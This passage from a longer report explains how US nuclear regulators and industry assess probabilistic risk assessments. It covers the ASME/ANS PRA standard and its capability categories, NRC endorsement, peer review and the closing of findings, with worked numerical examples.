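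In 2020, Gilbertson and colleagues expected Revision 4 to endorse the next edition of the ASME/ANS standard. The societies published that edition in 2022, and ASME (2024) issued another in March 2024, which ANS says has a section on new methods. But Revision 3 was still the latest version in *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, the NRC's list of reactor guides, when the NRC last reviewed the list in August 2025. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022) proposed a Revision 4, mainly to match a planned change in licensing rules, but it still relied on the 2009 standard. In 2025, the NRC was therefore still endorsing a 16-year-old edition and had not endorsed either of the two newer ones.

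### Why the NRC did not wait for complete models

When the NRC issued the trial guide, there was no finished standard for PRAs of fires or of accidents during shutdown. If the Commission had put off risk-informed decisions until licensees had complete models that met complete standards, few licensees would have paid for such models without getting anything in return.

It chose a phased approach, which NRC staff turned into a plan, usually cited as SECY-04-0118, in July 2004. Licensees could go on using the available methods while the NRC and the engineering societies finished the guidance. The plan's phases set progressively higher expectations:

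- In Phase 1, staff judged each PRA case by case, as they already did.
- In Phase 2, a licensee had to meet the available standards for every hazard and operating state that mattered to its request.
- In Phase 3, the NRC would have guidance in place for a single PRA that could support all the uses then expected. It aimed to finish this by the end of 2008.
- Phase 4 would bring a complete, state-of-the-art PRA. The Commission left it without a schedule.

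The NRC never made Phase 4 a general requirement for operating plants. In 2018 it noted that many PRAs did not have full scope, and that standards for shutdown accidents and Level 2 PRAs were still under development.

This plan led to the policy that forced the licensee in the example to build a fire PRA. The policy raises expectations gradually, because once the regulator endorses a standard for a hazard that matters, licensees can no longer use a rougher method for it. Where no endorsed standard exists, a licensee may be able to use a less rigorous analysis, even though the lack of a standard doesn't make the hazard any smaller.

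### Two uses that depend on the PRA in different ways

The first is equipment categorisation under 10 CFR 50.69, a rule the NRC adopted in November 2004. The older rules class equipment as safety-related by its role in a set of deterministic accidents. Safety-related equipment needs special treatment, such as stricter quality assurance, testing and documentation, which makes it expensive to buy and maintain.

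Under 50.69, a licensee uses its PRA and a panel of experts to sort equipment by how much it matters to safety. Safety-related equipment of low importance no longer needs most of the special treatment, though the licensee must still have reasonable confidence that it will work. Equipment that matters to safety but was never labeled safety-related gets more attention.

Pessimistic modelling can hide a component's importance. One common test counts a component as important if the sequences that include its failure make up more than 0.5% of the CDF. Suppose the sequences involving a pump add up to 4 in 10 million a year, at a plant with a CDF of 4 in 100,000 a year. The pump's share is 1%, so it counts as important. If an overcautious fire model raises the plant's CDF to 16 in 100,000 without changing the pump's sequences, the pump's share drops to 0.25% and it looks unimportant. The NRC warns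 that biases like this are a particular problem for importance rankings when analysts combine hazards.

The other use is risk-informed completion times under TSTF-505, a template for licence changes drawn up by an industry task force. A completion time is how long a plant may run with a piece of equipment out of service before it must start shutting down. It is traditionally fixed, often at 72 hours. Under TSTF-505, a licensee can calculate a longer one from the plant's actual condition, up to a maximum (or "backstop") of 30 days.

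The calculation uses a budget for added risk. The time runs out when the added probability of core damage reaches 1 in 100,000, and there is a separate limit for large early releases. If losing a generator raises the CDF by 2 in 10,000 per year, the budget lasts for a twentieth of a year, or about 18 days. If a pump then fails and the increase becomes 6 in 10,000, the whole budget would last only about six days at that rate, and the licensee must recalculate the deadline.

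Once the NRC has approved the programme, the licensee does these calculations without asking each time. If the true increase in risk is three times what the PRA shows, the plant could take on three times the risk its budget allows before anyone noticed. Gilbertson and colleagues therefore put completion times at the most demanding end of a scale of PRA uses and equipment categorisation much lower. Before Revision 3, NRC staff required licensees with these programmes to get permission before adopting PRA methods outside approved boundaries.

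The NRC is now considering giving licensees more freedom. In August 2026, NRC staff and the industry task force discussed extending the 30-day maximum, according to the agency's *Items of Interest* (2026). In July, the NRC had also proposed changing 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on which plant changes licensees can make without prior approval. Under the proposal, licensees could use PRA results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency, according to the NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026). The agency expected to publish the final rule in December 2026.

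## What the ASME/ANS standard requires

ASME and ANS maintain the standard for base PRAs through a joint committee. The membership list in ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) includes people from plant operators, reactor manufacturers, consultancies, national laboratories and the NRC. Plant operators therefore help write the criteria for judging their own models, alongside staff from the NRC, which relies on the results.

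The standard covers accidents that begin while the reactor is producing power, up to and including core damage and large early releases. The only hazards it explicitly excludes are deliberate attacks such as sabotage and terrorism.

### How the standard is organised

*A Review of ASME/ANS PRA Standard 2022* (Jung, Jin and Kang, 2024) lists five levels. The last column of this table follows one requirement on failure data through each level.

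| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part | The requirements for one hazard group | Part 2, internal events |
| Technical element | One of the analyses that make up the model | Data analysis (DA) |
| High-level requirement | An objective of that analysis, in general terms | DA-D, estimating failure probabilities and similar values |
| Supporting requirement | A specific thing the analyst must do to meet the objective | DA-D1, combining plant records with industry records |
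| Capability category | How thoroughly the analyst must do it | Category II |

The high-level requirements apply to every category. They are broad enough to allow different approaches, and a PRA meets each one by meeting the supporting requirements under it.

Part 2 affects much more than internal events. Analysts build their models of fires, floods and earthquakes by modifying the internal-events model, so a mistake about how the plant responds to a failed pump carries over to the other hazards. Part 2 has eight technical elements:

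| Technical element | What the analyst must do |
|---|---|
| Initiating events (IE) | Search each system for failures that could upset the plant, and group the resulting events by how the plant would respond |
| Accident sequences (AS) | Trace the paths from each group of events to recovery or core damage, including the ways one failure affects another |
| Success criteria (SC) | Work out the minimum equipment that would prevent core damage, using engineering analyses that fit the plant |
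| Systems analysis (SY) | Find the combinations of failures that would disable each system, including common-cause failures, human errors and equipment out for maintenance |
| Human reliability (HR) | Identify errors that leave equipment unable to work before an accident, and failures to act during one, and estimate their probabilities |
| Data analysis (DA) | Estimate the frequencies of initiating events and the failure probabilities of equipment |
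| Quantification (QU) | Combine everything into a CDF, find the main contributors and examine the uncertainty |
| LERF analysis (LE) | Follow the core-damage sequences through the containment far enough to estimate LERF |

Several of these requirements address problems that made the Individual Plant Examinations hard to compare. Systems analysis must include common-cause failures, which Susquehanna's analysts had removed for the diesel generators. Success criteria must come from engineering analysis, whereas analysts' judgement had caused some of the earlier disagreement about pumps in a steam-filled building.

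A large model produces so many cut sets that the software drops those below a chosen frequency. Under the quantification requirements, the analyst must also set this cut-off low enough that lowering it further hardly changes the CDF.

The 2009 edition has about 250 supporting requirements for internal events alone. Many of them apply to every system or every estimate in the model, so reviewers need a rule for partial compliance. The NRC treats a requirement as met if the analysts followed it in most places and the exceptions are isolated mistakes. If they ignored it throughout, for example by never defining which parts belong to a "pump" when counting pump failures, they have not met it. In both cases the licensee must correct the errors or show that they don't matter to its request.

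### What the three categories demanded

The categories differ in how detailed the model is, how much it uses information from the plant itself, and how realistic it is. Category I is the minimum, and Category II is current good practice. Category III went beyond current good practice, but the societies have since abolished it.

Requirement DA-D1 concerns failure data. In Categories II and III of the 2009 edition, an analyst who combined industry and plant records had to use Bayes' theorem or an equivalent method and give each source a suitable weight. Suppose industry records suggest that a type of pump fails once in 100 starts, and the analyst gives this the weight of 100 observed starts. If the plant's own pumps have failed 4 times in 100 starts, the combined estimate is (1 + 4) ÷ (100 + 100), or 0.025 failures per start.

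Category I had no such rule, so an analyst could use the industry figure of 0.01 for an ordinary pump. In the two-pump example, replacing 0.01 with 0.025 for both pumps would roughly triple the core damage frequency.

Requirement HR-G3 concerns the probability that operators fail to respond correctly during an accident. In Category I, the analyst had to consider a few factors, including how complicated the response would be. Categories II and III required more factors, including how clear the alarms and instrument readings would be in the particular accident and plant being analyzed. For example, an alarm that stands out after a single pump failure may be one of dozens after a power failure.

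Categories II and III often had the same wording, as they did for these factors. Requirement QU-A3, on calculating the CDF, differed in all three:

- **Category I:** the analyst produced a point estimate, a single figure with no allowance for uncertainty in the inputs.
- **Category II:** the analyst estimated the mean CDF, allowing for uncertainty that several inputs share where this was significant.
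- **Category III:** the analyst had to calculate the mean instead of estimating it.

Shared uncertainty matters when a cut set contains similar components. Suppose two identical valves must both fail, and the analyst takes their failure probability from the same records. The true value is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019, so the average is 0.01. Squaring that average gives a probability of 0.0001 that both valves fail. But the probability of both failing is 0.000001 if the true value is 0.001, and 0.000361 if it is 0.019. These average 0.000181, which is 81% higher than the simple estimate. With three valves, the correct average would be more than three times the simple estimate. This problem is different from common-cause failure because it arises even if nothing makes the valves fail together, since any error in the estimated failure probability applies to all of them.

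Some requirements were the same in every category. Wakefield (2018), in *2018 Status of "Requirements for Low Power and Shutdown Probabilistic Risk Assessment"*, gives an example from a related standard for reactors that are shut down. Analysts who grouped several plant conditions had to represent the group by its most severe conditions. Only Categories II and III also required them to reconsider the grouping if the first results suggested that it hid an important risk. The entry for Category I was "No re-evaluation required".

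### Why a PRA has no overall grade

Reviewers give a category to each supporting requirement and don't average the results. A PRA might reach Category II for failure data but only Category I for some operator actions. The lower category may be good enough if the request doesn't involve those actions.

The NRC expects Category II to be enough for most requests and accepts Category I for some requirements. Some requests need more than Category II. For example, current good practice leaves most pipe failures out of a base PRA, so a licensee that wants to change how it inspects pipes needs to add them.

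Category II also lets analysts concentrate on the parts of the model that contribute most to risk. The NRC counts an equipment failure or human error as significant if it meets the 0.5% test that licensees use to categorise equipment, or if the risk would more than double were it certain to happen. The second test identifies equipment that the plant depends on heavily but that contributes little to the CDF because it seldom fails. Both tests use the PRA's own results, so if the model badly underestimates a failure's importance, the analyst may have no reason to examine it more closely.

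### What changed in 2022 and 2024

The 2022 edition removed Category III. ASME explains that Category II already calls for refined and realistic analysis of the risk-significant parts, and that a standard for minimum requirements need not go further, though analysts still can. The change probably matters little to most licensees, since Category II was already the usual target, and the 2009 edition, which the NRC still endorsed in 2025, keeps all three categories.

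The drafters also tried to make the remaining two categories clearer. According to Wakefield, they would no longer accept "No requirement" as the text for Category I. If they required analysts to "justify" something, they had to explain what justification would be acceptable. They also had to explain words such as "realistic" and "significant", and avoid phrases like "reasonably complete identification". These rules suggest that earlier editions left much of the interpretation to the reader.

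The 2022 edition has considerably more supporting requirements overall, although Jung and colleagues found that the number for fires fell from 169 to 139. The changes in the 2024 edition are mostly editorial. It expands only two requirements, HR-G3 and HR-H2, both on human reliability.

### Requirements without methods

The standard sets out what an acceptable PRA must contain, and leaves the choice of methods largely to the analyst. Jung and colleagues call this "what-to-do", as opposed to the "how-to-do" in separate guidance. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, publishes such guidance for data analysis, explaining how to choose a starting distribution for a Bayesian estimate, count failures and document the result (EPRI, 2013).

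With this freedom, two owners of identical plants can both meet the standard and report different CDFs. The NRC lists several issues on which experts have no agreed model, including leaks from reactor coolant pump seals, success criteria and human reliability. These were among the main sources of disagreement in the Individual Plant Examinations. Analysts now have to identify such choices, document them and assess their effect on the results. This helps reviewers see why two estimates differ, but not which is right.

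### How the NRC endorses the standard

NRC staff review the standard requirement by requirement. For each one, they state no objection, add a clarification where the text is ambiguous, or add a qualification where they have a technical concern. They print replacement wording for clarifications and qualifications. A licensee that follows the published standard but ignores these changes has not fully met the version that the NRC endorses.

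The staff had no objection to more than 90% of the 2009 edition's supporting requirements for internal events. Most of the roughly twenty changes were clarifications. Some were small, such as spelling out that the "quality" of a written procedure includes its logical structure and ease of use. Others were more substantial. The societies' version of DA-D1 allowed Bayes' theorem "or equivalent", but the staff pointed out that no other approved process for combining the data was available. The staff also changed a statement that analysts "should" use outside experts in certain cases to "shall", because "should" did not set a minimum requirement.

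The only two qualifications for internal events concerned repairs. An analyst can reduce a plant's estimated risk by assuming that workers will sometimes fix broken equipment before the core is damaged. Under requirement DA-C15, analysts had to collect evidence on repairs from the plant "or" from the wider industry. The staff worried that analysts might ignore the plant's own record, so the staff required analysts to use it and to add industry experience where there was too little plant data.

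The standard required analysts to collect repair data, but not to turn the data into a probability. The NRC wrote a requirement, DA-D9, requiring analysts to estimate, for each accident sequence, the chance that workers fail to make the repair in time. In 1997, reviewers had found that optimistic assumptions about repair were one of the weaknesses in Comanche Peak's PRA.

The endorsement does not cover the documents that the standard cites. The staff take no position on nearly all of them, so a licensee can't defend a method just by pointing out that an endorsed standard cites it.

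### The argument over the first edition

ASME's drafting team released a draft of the standard for public comment in February 1999. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the Commission, responded the next month in *Proposed ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1999). The committee thought the draft struck a good balance between rigid rules, which could hold back better models, and a simple list of every method in use, which would make them all look equally credible.

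The committee added that "merely meeting the requirements" would not guarantee an acceptable PRA, because the draft did not prescribe methods. It therefore supported the draft's requirement for peer review. It also suggested that reviewers take part while analysts were still building the model.

Many other readers found the draft too rigid. ASME received 49 responses containing more than 2,000 comments. In the meeting transcript *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2000), Ron Simard, who chaired the drafting team, told the committee that people had complained about the number of "shall" statements. They also wanted a standard that suited the wide variety of existing PRAs and their different uses. The team's next draft offered three categories of requirements and gave more prominence to the procedure for applying a PRA to a decision.

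This flexibility meant that PRAs of very different quality could now meet the standard, the committee wrote in *Proposed Final ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (July 2000). It would therefore not be valid to argue that NRC staff should accept a PRA "simply because it meets the Standard", and staff would still have to assess each PRA case by case. The committee found the differences between the categories unclear, especially in their treatment of uncertainty. It also wanted ASME to delete a discussion of which categories particular uses needed, because readers might take it as a promise of acceptance.

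The drafters had argued for the standard at the meeting three weeks earlier. Simard said that the heart of the standard was the procedure for using it. Users would check the PRA against a decision's needs one requirement at a time, and only the parts relevant to that decision would have to reach the necessary level. Sidney Bernsen, who chaired the ASME committee responsible for the standard, said that the team had designed it to support existing PRAs. If a PRA had weaknesses, the owner could improve the model or add a separate analysis.

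The two sides were closer than the July letter might suggest, because the advisory committee also thought that a PRA's quality depended on the decision it was used for. For example, the committee said that leaving out recovery actions would not make a PRA worse for a decision that those actions didn't affect. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much the standard could settle in advance. ASME's representatives told the committee that they would consider revising the disputed discussion.

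Mario Bonaca, a committee member, raised a more basic objection at the June meeting. The drafters' procedure relied on users knowing beforehand which parts of the model mattered. In his experience, PRAs kept revealing dependencies that specialists hadn't imagined, mostly in support systems. Someone who started with a simple model might never discover the dependency that made a more detailed one necessary. Bonaca asked for a clear warning about this, and Simard called the comment useful.

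### What happened after 2002

After ASME's 2002 standard, ANS issued separate standards for external hazards in 2003 and fires in 2007, and the two societies combined all three in 2008.

Agreement has come more slowly on other kinds of PRA. The societies authorised work on the shutdown standard in 2003, but Wakefield reports that ballots in 2005, 2008, 2009 and 2013 failed to reach consensus. He attributes the large number of comments partly to disagreement about whether the industry needed such a standard and what it should cover. The committee approved a version for trial use in 2014. The Level 2 standard also entered trial use that year, and ANS (2024) announced the full version ten years later. The standard for reactors not cooled by ordinary water came out in 2021, and the NRC endorsed it for trial use in March 2022, according to NRC's *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic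 Risk Assessment Standard*.

Later practice supports the advisory committee's main point. Besides compliance with the standard, the NRC requires a peer review and an examination of the assumptions that matter to the request. It also warns licensees against assuming that current good practice is enough for every use. A list of categories doesn't show which ones a decision needs, so regulators need clear rules for individual uses. South Korea has a system similar to the American one, but Jung and colleagues say its regulatory guidance lacks detail on how to interpret peer review results for a particular purpose.

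The committee's complaint about unclear categories also looks justified. The NRC had to clarify many of the requirements, and the 2022 edition banned some of the vague wording and dropped one category.

The drafters were right that grading by requirement would work in practice, and every edition has kept it. The NRC now relies on the standard more heavily than the committee's letter suggested. Under the agency's guide, staff may assume that an analysis is "technically correct" if the relevant parts of the PRA meet the standard, including the NRC's changes. The committee had expected staff to keep judging the adequacy of each PRA, but they now leave most of that work to the peer reviewers.

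The NRC's guide also addresses part of Bonaca's objection. Every base PRA, whatever category it reaches, must be detailed enough to capture the dependencies built into the plant, including those in support systems. That rules out the crudest models, but analysts and reviewers still have to find the dependencies.

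## How industry peer review works

Peer reviewers, most of whom work for other plant operators or for contractors, grade a PRA against the standard. They come together for one review, spend a week with the licensee and write a report. NRC staff then rely on the results when they judge the licensee's requests.

Peer reviews began before the standard existed. By 2000, reactor owners' groups (associations of licensees with similar reactors) had been running a review programme for several years. According to a 2002 NRC account, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation, sent the agency a written procedure, NEI 00-02, in April 2000. Reviewers used it to grade each part of a PRA against the industry's own criteria.

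After ASME published its standard in 2002, NEI compared its own Grade 3 with ASME's Category II. NEI found that Grade 3 left out some of ASME's requirements, according to the NRC memo *Results of the Regulatory Guide (RG) 1.200 Implementation Pilot Program* (Tschiltz, 2005). Licensees were to check the missing requirements themselves instead of repeating the reviews.

Later guides used the standard directly. NEI's *Process for Performing Follow-on PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME PRA Standard* (NEI 05-04, 2005) covered follow-on reviews, NEI 07-12 covered fire PRAs, and NEI 12-13 (2012) covered external hazards such as earthquakes.

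NEI 17-07 then put all these reviews under one procedure. Anderson (2018), of NEI, sent the NRC a draft that still had the agency staff's comments in the margins. The comments are unusually frank about how reviews worked in practice. Anderson (2019) followed with a second revision, which did not adopt a few of the staff's comments as written. The NRC endorsed that revision in 2020, and some of its details may differ from the 2018 draft.

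### Before the team arrives

The licensee first assesses its own PRA. Its analysts go through the standard one requirement at a time and record which capability category they think the PRA meets, why, and which document shows it. This lets them fix problems early and helps the reviewers find the relevant documents. The reviewers don't have to accept the licensee's grades, and can ask for any other document they need. One NRC commenter called this a "very nice description" of self-assessment, but said the few actual examples had only listed the grades the licensee gave itself.

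An owners' group or a contractor organises the review. Under the draft that Anderson sent, a full review takes five to eight people. The leader needs at least ten years of experience in nuclear PRA. The other members normally need:

- a degree in engineering, science or mathematics, or equivalent experience
- five years of work in nuclear plants or nuclear PRA
- three years of work in PRA, or in the technical area they will review
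- experience of building or managing a PRA of the same type.

Some reviews also need specialists, such as people trained to judge how equipment would hold up in an earthquake. The licensee sees the reviewers' résumés and has the final say on who joins the team.

The documents should reach the reviewers four weeks before the site visit, and each reviewer spends about a working week on them. Including the week on site, a team of five to eight puts in 10 to 16 person-weeks before it finishes the report. NEI estimates that the licensee spends another 11 to 15 person-weeks, including three or four on the self-assessment. This estimate assumes good documentation and excludes the work of fixing whatever the reviewers find.

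### The week on site

The team meets on Sunday evening to go over the schedule and agree on how to apply the grades. On Monday the licensee's analysts present the plant and the model, and some reviewers may walk through the plant, for example to examine the flood barriers in a review of an external flood PRA. For the rest of the week, groups of two or three reviewers work through the technical elements. They question the analysts, ask them to rerun the model with different assumptions, and check how the licensee keeps the PRA up to date.

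Reviewers have to work fast. If four pairs split the roughly 250 supporting requirements for internal events over four full days, each pair would have to grade about 16 a day, or one every half hour.

That pace helps explain why NEI describes peer review as "a sampling process, not an exhaustive quality assurance process". The ASME/ANS standard allows sampling, as long as reviewers see enough of the PRA to agree on whether its methods are adequate. NRC staff repeatedly objected that reviewers must look at every requirement. Otherwise, a requirement with no finding might simply not have been checked. NEI changed the draft so that a full review must either cover each requirement or record that it doesn't apply, but reviewers can still choose how deeply to look.

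Each small group proposes capability categories for its part of the PRA, and the whole team settles them in a consensus session. The draft defines consensus as a majority in one passage and as unanimous agreement in another. A reviewer who still disagrees can put a dissenting opinion in the report, but it doesn't count as a finding.

NEI wants dissent only in exceptional cases because dissent is "highly undesirable" for the licensee. This puts some pressure on the review team to agree. An earlier wording called for leaders who could "drive" consensus. An NRC commenter thought that sounded like bullying, and NEI changed "drive" to "achieve".

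On Friday afternoon the team presents its preliminary results. After that, it pursues only the questions it has already raised. The licensee can comment once on the draft report. The final report gives a category for each requirement, the reasons for it, and any findings and dissenting opinions. Licensees generally treat these reports as proprietary. Their applications typically include only summaries of the findings, according to NRC (2014), a paper from the agency's working group on PRA quality.

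### What a finding is, and how one would be resolved

Reviewers record their comments as "facts and observations". A finding is a defect the licensee must deal with for the PRA to meet the standard. A suggestion is an improvement the licensee could skip without appreciably changing the results, such as an editorial correction. A best practice is something other licensees might want to copy. Some older reviews used letters from A to D instead.

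If the PRA doesn't meet a requirement, the reviewers should write a finding. They can also write one even if the PRA meets the requirement, for example if the analysts did most of the work properly but made one mistake.

An assumption that NRC staff mention can illustrate the process. A model assumes that the plant's batteries will last six hours after a power failure, although they were designed to last four. This could matter a lot, because cooling in a blackout can depend on how long the batteries last.

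A reviewer who notices the six-hour figure would ask for the calculation behind it. If the analysts have none, the reviewer drafts a finding that identifies the requirement, explains why the problem matters and suggests a solution. The team discusses it in the consensus session, and the licensee can hear about it at one of the daily briefings. Promising to fix the model doesn't get the finding withdrawn, because the report describes the PRA as it was during the review.

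The licensee could then change the battery life in the model to four hours, or produce an analysis showing that the batteries would last six hours if operators switched off less important equipment. Before closing the finding, reviewers would check that the licensee had updated the model and its documentation. They would also sample other parts of the model for the same mistake and confirm that the PRA now meets the requirement at Category II.

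But this process depends on reviewers noticing the problem. An NRC commenter pointed out that another plant might make the same unjustified six-hour assumption and receive no finding, because its reviewers missed the figure or thought it was reasonable. A short list of findings may therefore mean that the PRA is good or that the review was lenient.

### Closing findings without going back to the NRC

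In 2014, the only accepted way to close a finding was another peer review. Until it had one, the licensee had to keep describing the finding and its response in applications, even if it had fixed the problem years before. These descriptions often led to more questions from NRC staff.

NRC staff also complained that some licensees answered a finding only by disagreeing with the reviewers. Others labelled a problem "documentation only" when the reviewers had lacked the documents they needed to check the analysis. The NRC told licensees preparing earthquake PRAs that staff generally have to send a formal question if they can't tell from the paperwork on a finding whether the PRA meets the requirement.

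The NRC working group compared five ways to close findings:

| Who would close the finding | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The original reviewers | They know the problem best | They are hard to reassemble |
| A new peer review team | It can apply the latest standard | It is expensive and may produce new findings |
| NRC staff | Later questions become much less likely | It takes a lot of time from both sides |
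| The licensee | It costs little extra | It is not fully independent |
| A mixture, depending on the finding | It matches the effort to the problem | Someone has to sort the findings |

Industry representatives argued that a licensee's own employees could be independent reviewers of its PRA if they had not been involved in it. NRC staff doubted this, because companies with several plants tend to use the same methods at all of them. An employee who rejected a colleague's solution might also be rejecting the one used at their own plant.

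The two sides agreed on the mixture. But in February 2016, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Response Concerning Industry Comments* (2016), NEI proposed closure by an independent team instead, without first discussing it with the NRC. That June, NEI accused the NRC of departing from the agreement. The NRC rejected the charge but sent staff to observe trials of the new approach. The final procedure, Appendix X, dates from March 2017 (NRC, *Final Revision Of Appendix X to NEI 05-04 /07-12/12-16*, 2017).

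Two qualified reviewers normally examine each finding, though one is enough if the finding concerns a single requirement. They must not have worked on the relevant part of the PRA, but they may have belonged to the team that wrote the finding. They mark the finding as closed, partially closed or open, and the licensee must still report a partially closed finding as open. Once their team issues a report closing a finding, the licensee can leave that finding out of its applications, although NRC staff can still ask for the records in an audit.

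The team can't issue new findings. If the reviewers notice another defect, they tell the licensee, which decides how to follow it up. The team's report must mention significant new problems, but the licensee doesn't have to treat them as open findings.

NRC staff observed some of these reviews, including one of the Hope Creek fire PRA in September 2018 at the offices of the consultancy Jensen Hughes. According to NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report on Observations of Implementation*, they paid special attention to possible problems raised by earlier observations, including how the team classified changes to the PRA, whether its members were independent, how they worked together, and whether they checked the underlying requirements. The NRC and NEI met in July 2019 to discuss the staff's observations (Miller 2019, *Summary of July 19, 2019, Public Meeting with Nuclear Energy Institute*).

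According to a comment on the draft that Anderson sent, closure teams could let a licensee finish minor paperwork after the visit, such as filling in missing table entries. The commenter had seen this "creep" into larger pieces of work that reviewers might never check.

### When a changed PRA needs another review

A PRA has to change as the plant does. NEI recommends a comprehensive update at least every three years, or every second fuel cycle, but no more than once a year. Updating the model to include new failure records or reflect changes to equipment and procedures usually counts as PRA maintenance. A PRA upgrade introduces a new method, or changes the model's scope or capability, in a way that affects the significant accident sequences.

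Only an upgrade requires another peer review, which can be limited to the affected requirements. Entering new failure records with a method that reviewers have already accepted is not an upgrade, because there is no new method to judge. A new treatment of common-cause failure does need review, since earlier reviewers have not seen whether it suits the plant or whether the analyst can use it properly.

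But a large change can count as maintenance. Suppose a licensee installs another cooling system and models it with the methods it already uses. The estimated core damage frequency could fall by half without triggering a new peer review, even if the analysts made a serious mistake in the new fault tree. In 2014, staff in the NRC working group accepted that significant design changes need no new review if the methods stay the same.

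NRC staff and the industry disagreed about how often peer reviews happen. In an edit to the working group's paper, the industry wrote that most licensees would have fairly regular peer reviews anyway because of PRA upgrades. NRC staff replied that many licensees don't upgrade their PRAs and that repeat reviews of a whole PRA seemed to be rare. A commenter on the 2018 draft wrote that every US plant had had a peer review, but that some of these reviews predated the ASME standard and that the NRC had no mechanism to require another full review.

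It is also hard to define what counts as an upgrade. For example, an internal-events PRA might treat several initiating events as a group, and an analyst might then give one of them its own event tree in a fire PRA. NEI's draft says that this may not be an upgrade, because the method hasn't changed, but that reviewers should probably look at it anyway. An NRC commenter proposed asking instead whether carrying out the change properly requires an understanding beyond what the analysts had already used in the PRA.

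The licensee first judges whether a change is maintenance or an upgrade, and calling it maintenance saves the cost of a review. When the licensee asks an independent team to close a finding, it must therefore explain in writing how it classified the change, and the team checks the explanation. *Staff Activities on Regulatory Framework Support of Peer Review Process* (Drouin, 2018) listed upgrades among the main subjects of the NRC's planned revision to its guide. In the 2020 revision, the NRC endorsed a classification procedure from the owners' group for pressurised-water reactors.

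NRC staff have also visited eight facilities to learn how they keep their PRAs up to date. The visits were voluntary and not inspections, according to Zoulis's *Summary of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Observations*.

### Reviewing a new method

Some PRAs use a method that no peer review team has examined. Under the draft that Anderson sent, a newly developed method is one that analysts created separately from current practice or by fundamentally changing an existing method. The licensee has to explain the method's scope and limits, the science behind it, the data and the uncertainties. The licensee also has to understand why the results differ from those of similar methods.

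At least two people must review the method, and no reviewer can be one of its authors or work directly under one. Their acceptance doesn't amount to NRC approval. The part of their report that covers the method should be public, with plant details removed where necessary, so outsiders can see more of this review than of an ordinary one.

If a review team lacks the time or expertise to judge a method, it should record this and leave the method to a separate group of experts. An NRC commenter had never seen a team do so, and explained that reviewers are experts and "to admit they can't review a method is difficult". Instead, some teams called other people for help, while others talked among themselves until they were convinced they understood the method.

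NEI also proposed a vetting panel that would assess new methods outside any one plant's peer review. In 2016 NEI complained that the NRC seemed to want its own staff to review the methods again after the panel. The NRC replied that NEI's proposal let NRC staff accept or reject the panel's results. The 2020 revision of the guide instead relies on peer review, using the industry's detailed requirements for new methods.

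### How independent the reviewers are

NEI's draft automatically excludes only people who worked on the PRA under review. A licensee can use employees from its other plants as reviewers, or contractors who are doing other work for it. NEI argues that absolute independence may be impossible because so few people have the necessary expertise.

Licensees also review one another. The sample letter in the draft includes a request that the licensee name employees who can serve on other review teams in return. Reviewers may therefore have a reason to be lenient, since the people they review may later review them. A contractor may also be lenient to win future business from the company it is reviewing. But reviewers from other plants know where analysts tend to take shortcuts, and every licensee loses if the NRC stops trusting peer review.

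In 2014 the NRC working group found a shortage of experienced reviewers, especially for hazards other than internal events. New reviewers were joining, but others were retiring. The quality of recent reviews varied considerably, partly because some teams had limited expertise and some PRAs were unfinished.

NRC and industry working groups also examined reviewers' qualifications. The industry group thought the existing rules were clear but acknowledged that some résumés didn't show the relevant experience, which led NRC staff to ask questions when they reviewed applications. It recommended that licensees check résumés before the peer review, and NEI 17-07 adopted the recommendation. The check is useful, but the company under review performs it. An NRC commenter was also suspicious of later corrections, because on the few occasions when someone had questioned a reviewer's qualifications, an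 updated résumé had followed.

The NRC tested the system in 2004 and 2005. Its staff and contractors spent a week at each of five plants and graded the internal-events PRAs without consulting the earlier results. They compared their grades with the licensees' self-assessments or, at San Onofre in California, with the peer review. The grades generally agreed, and the NRC team found only a few defects that the licensees had not. Tschiltz concluded that peer review was an effective and efficient way to find weaknesses.

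This is good evidence that peer reviewers and NRC staff apply the standard in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they find every important defect, since both groups could miss the same ones. They also disagreed on some points. At three sites, NRC staff couldn't tell whether the models covered accidents that start at several reactors at once, although the licensee's review had graded that requirement as met.

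NRC staff also worried about the objectivity of self-assessment and peer review. At one or more plants, some reviewers had worked for the licensee before or after the review, or belonged to an organisation that supported the licensee. The licensee said nobody had reviewed their own work, but the staff still saw a potential conflict of interest. They warned licensees against treating self-assessment as a bookkeeping exercise. They also wanted licensees to make progress on findings even when no current application depended on them.

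The industry responded with more guidance on self-assessment. In May 2006, NEI sent the NRC a revision of NEI 00-02 (Pietrangelo, 2006). The revision added a procedure for comparing old peer reviews with the ASME standard, as endorsed by the NRC (NEI, 2006). It otherwise changed only the guide's contents page, summary and page headings, so it did not tighten the rules on who could be a reviewer.

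Some NRC staff remained unhappy. When the 2018 draft still listed greater consistency between reviews as a future hope, a commenter wrote that after almost 20 years the industry was "perhaps doing something fundamentally wrong". NEI deleted the phrase about consistency.

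## What regulator staff review, how long it takes and what can skip review

Peer reviewers compare a PRA with the standard, and NRC staff then decide whether the licensee may make the change it wants. The staff's review starts when the licensee files a license amendment request, a formal application to change its licence.

The NRC doesn't normally receive the PRA itself. The licensee keeps the fault trees, databases and software files, and sends a written description with the main results. In it, the licensee explains which hazards the model covers, summarises the peer reviews and open findings, reports the CDF and LERF, and lists the assumptions it considers important. Applications under TSTF-505, the programme of calculated repair deadlines, include documents on the PRA's technical adequacy, according to the NRC's template for approving them (Cusumano, 2018, *Draft Revised Model Safety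 Evaluation for Traveler TSTF-505*).

### From application to decision

Staff first check whether the application is complete enough to review. They can ask the licensee to supply what is missing, or turn the application away. A weak application that passes this check takes more staff time later. NRC's *Key Influencing Factors in Review Resources and Timeline* lists PRA quality and application quality among the common influences on the length of a review, and cites the "excessive" time staff spend gathering missing information.

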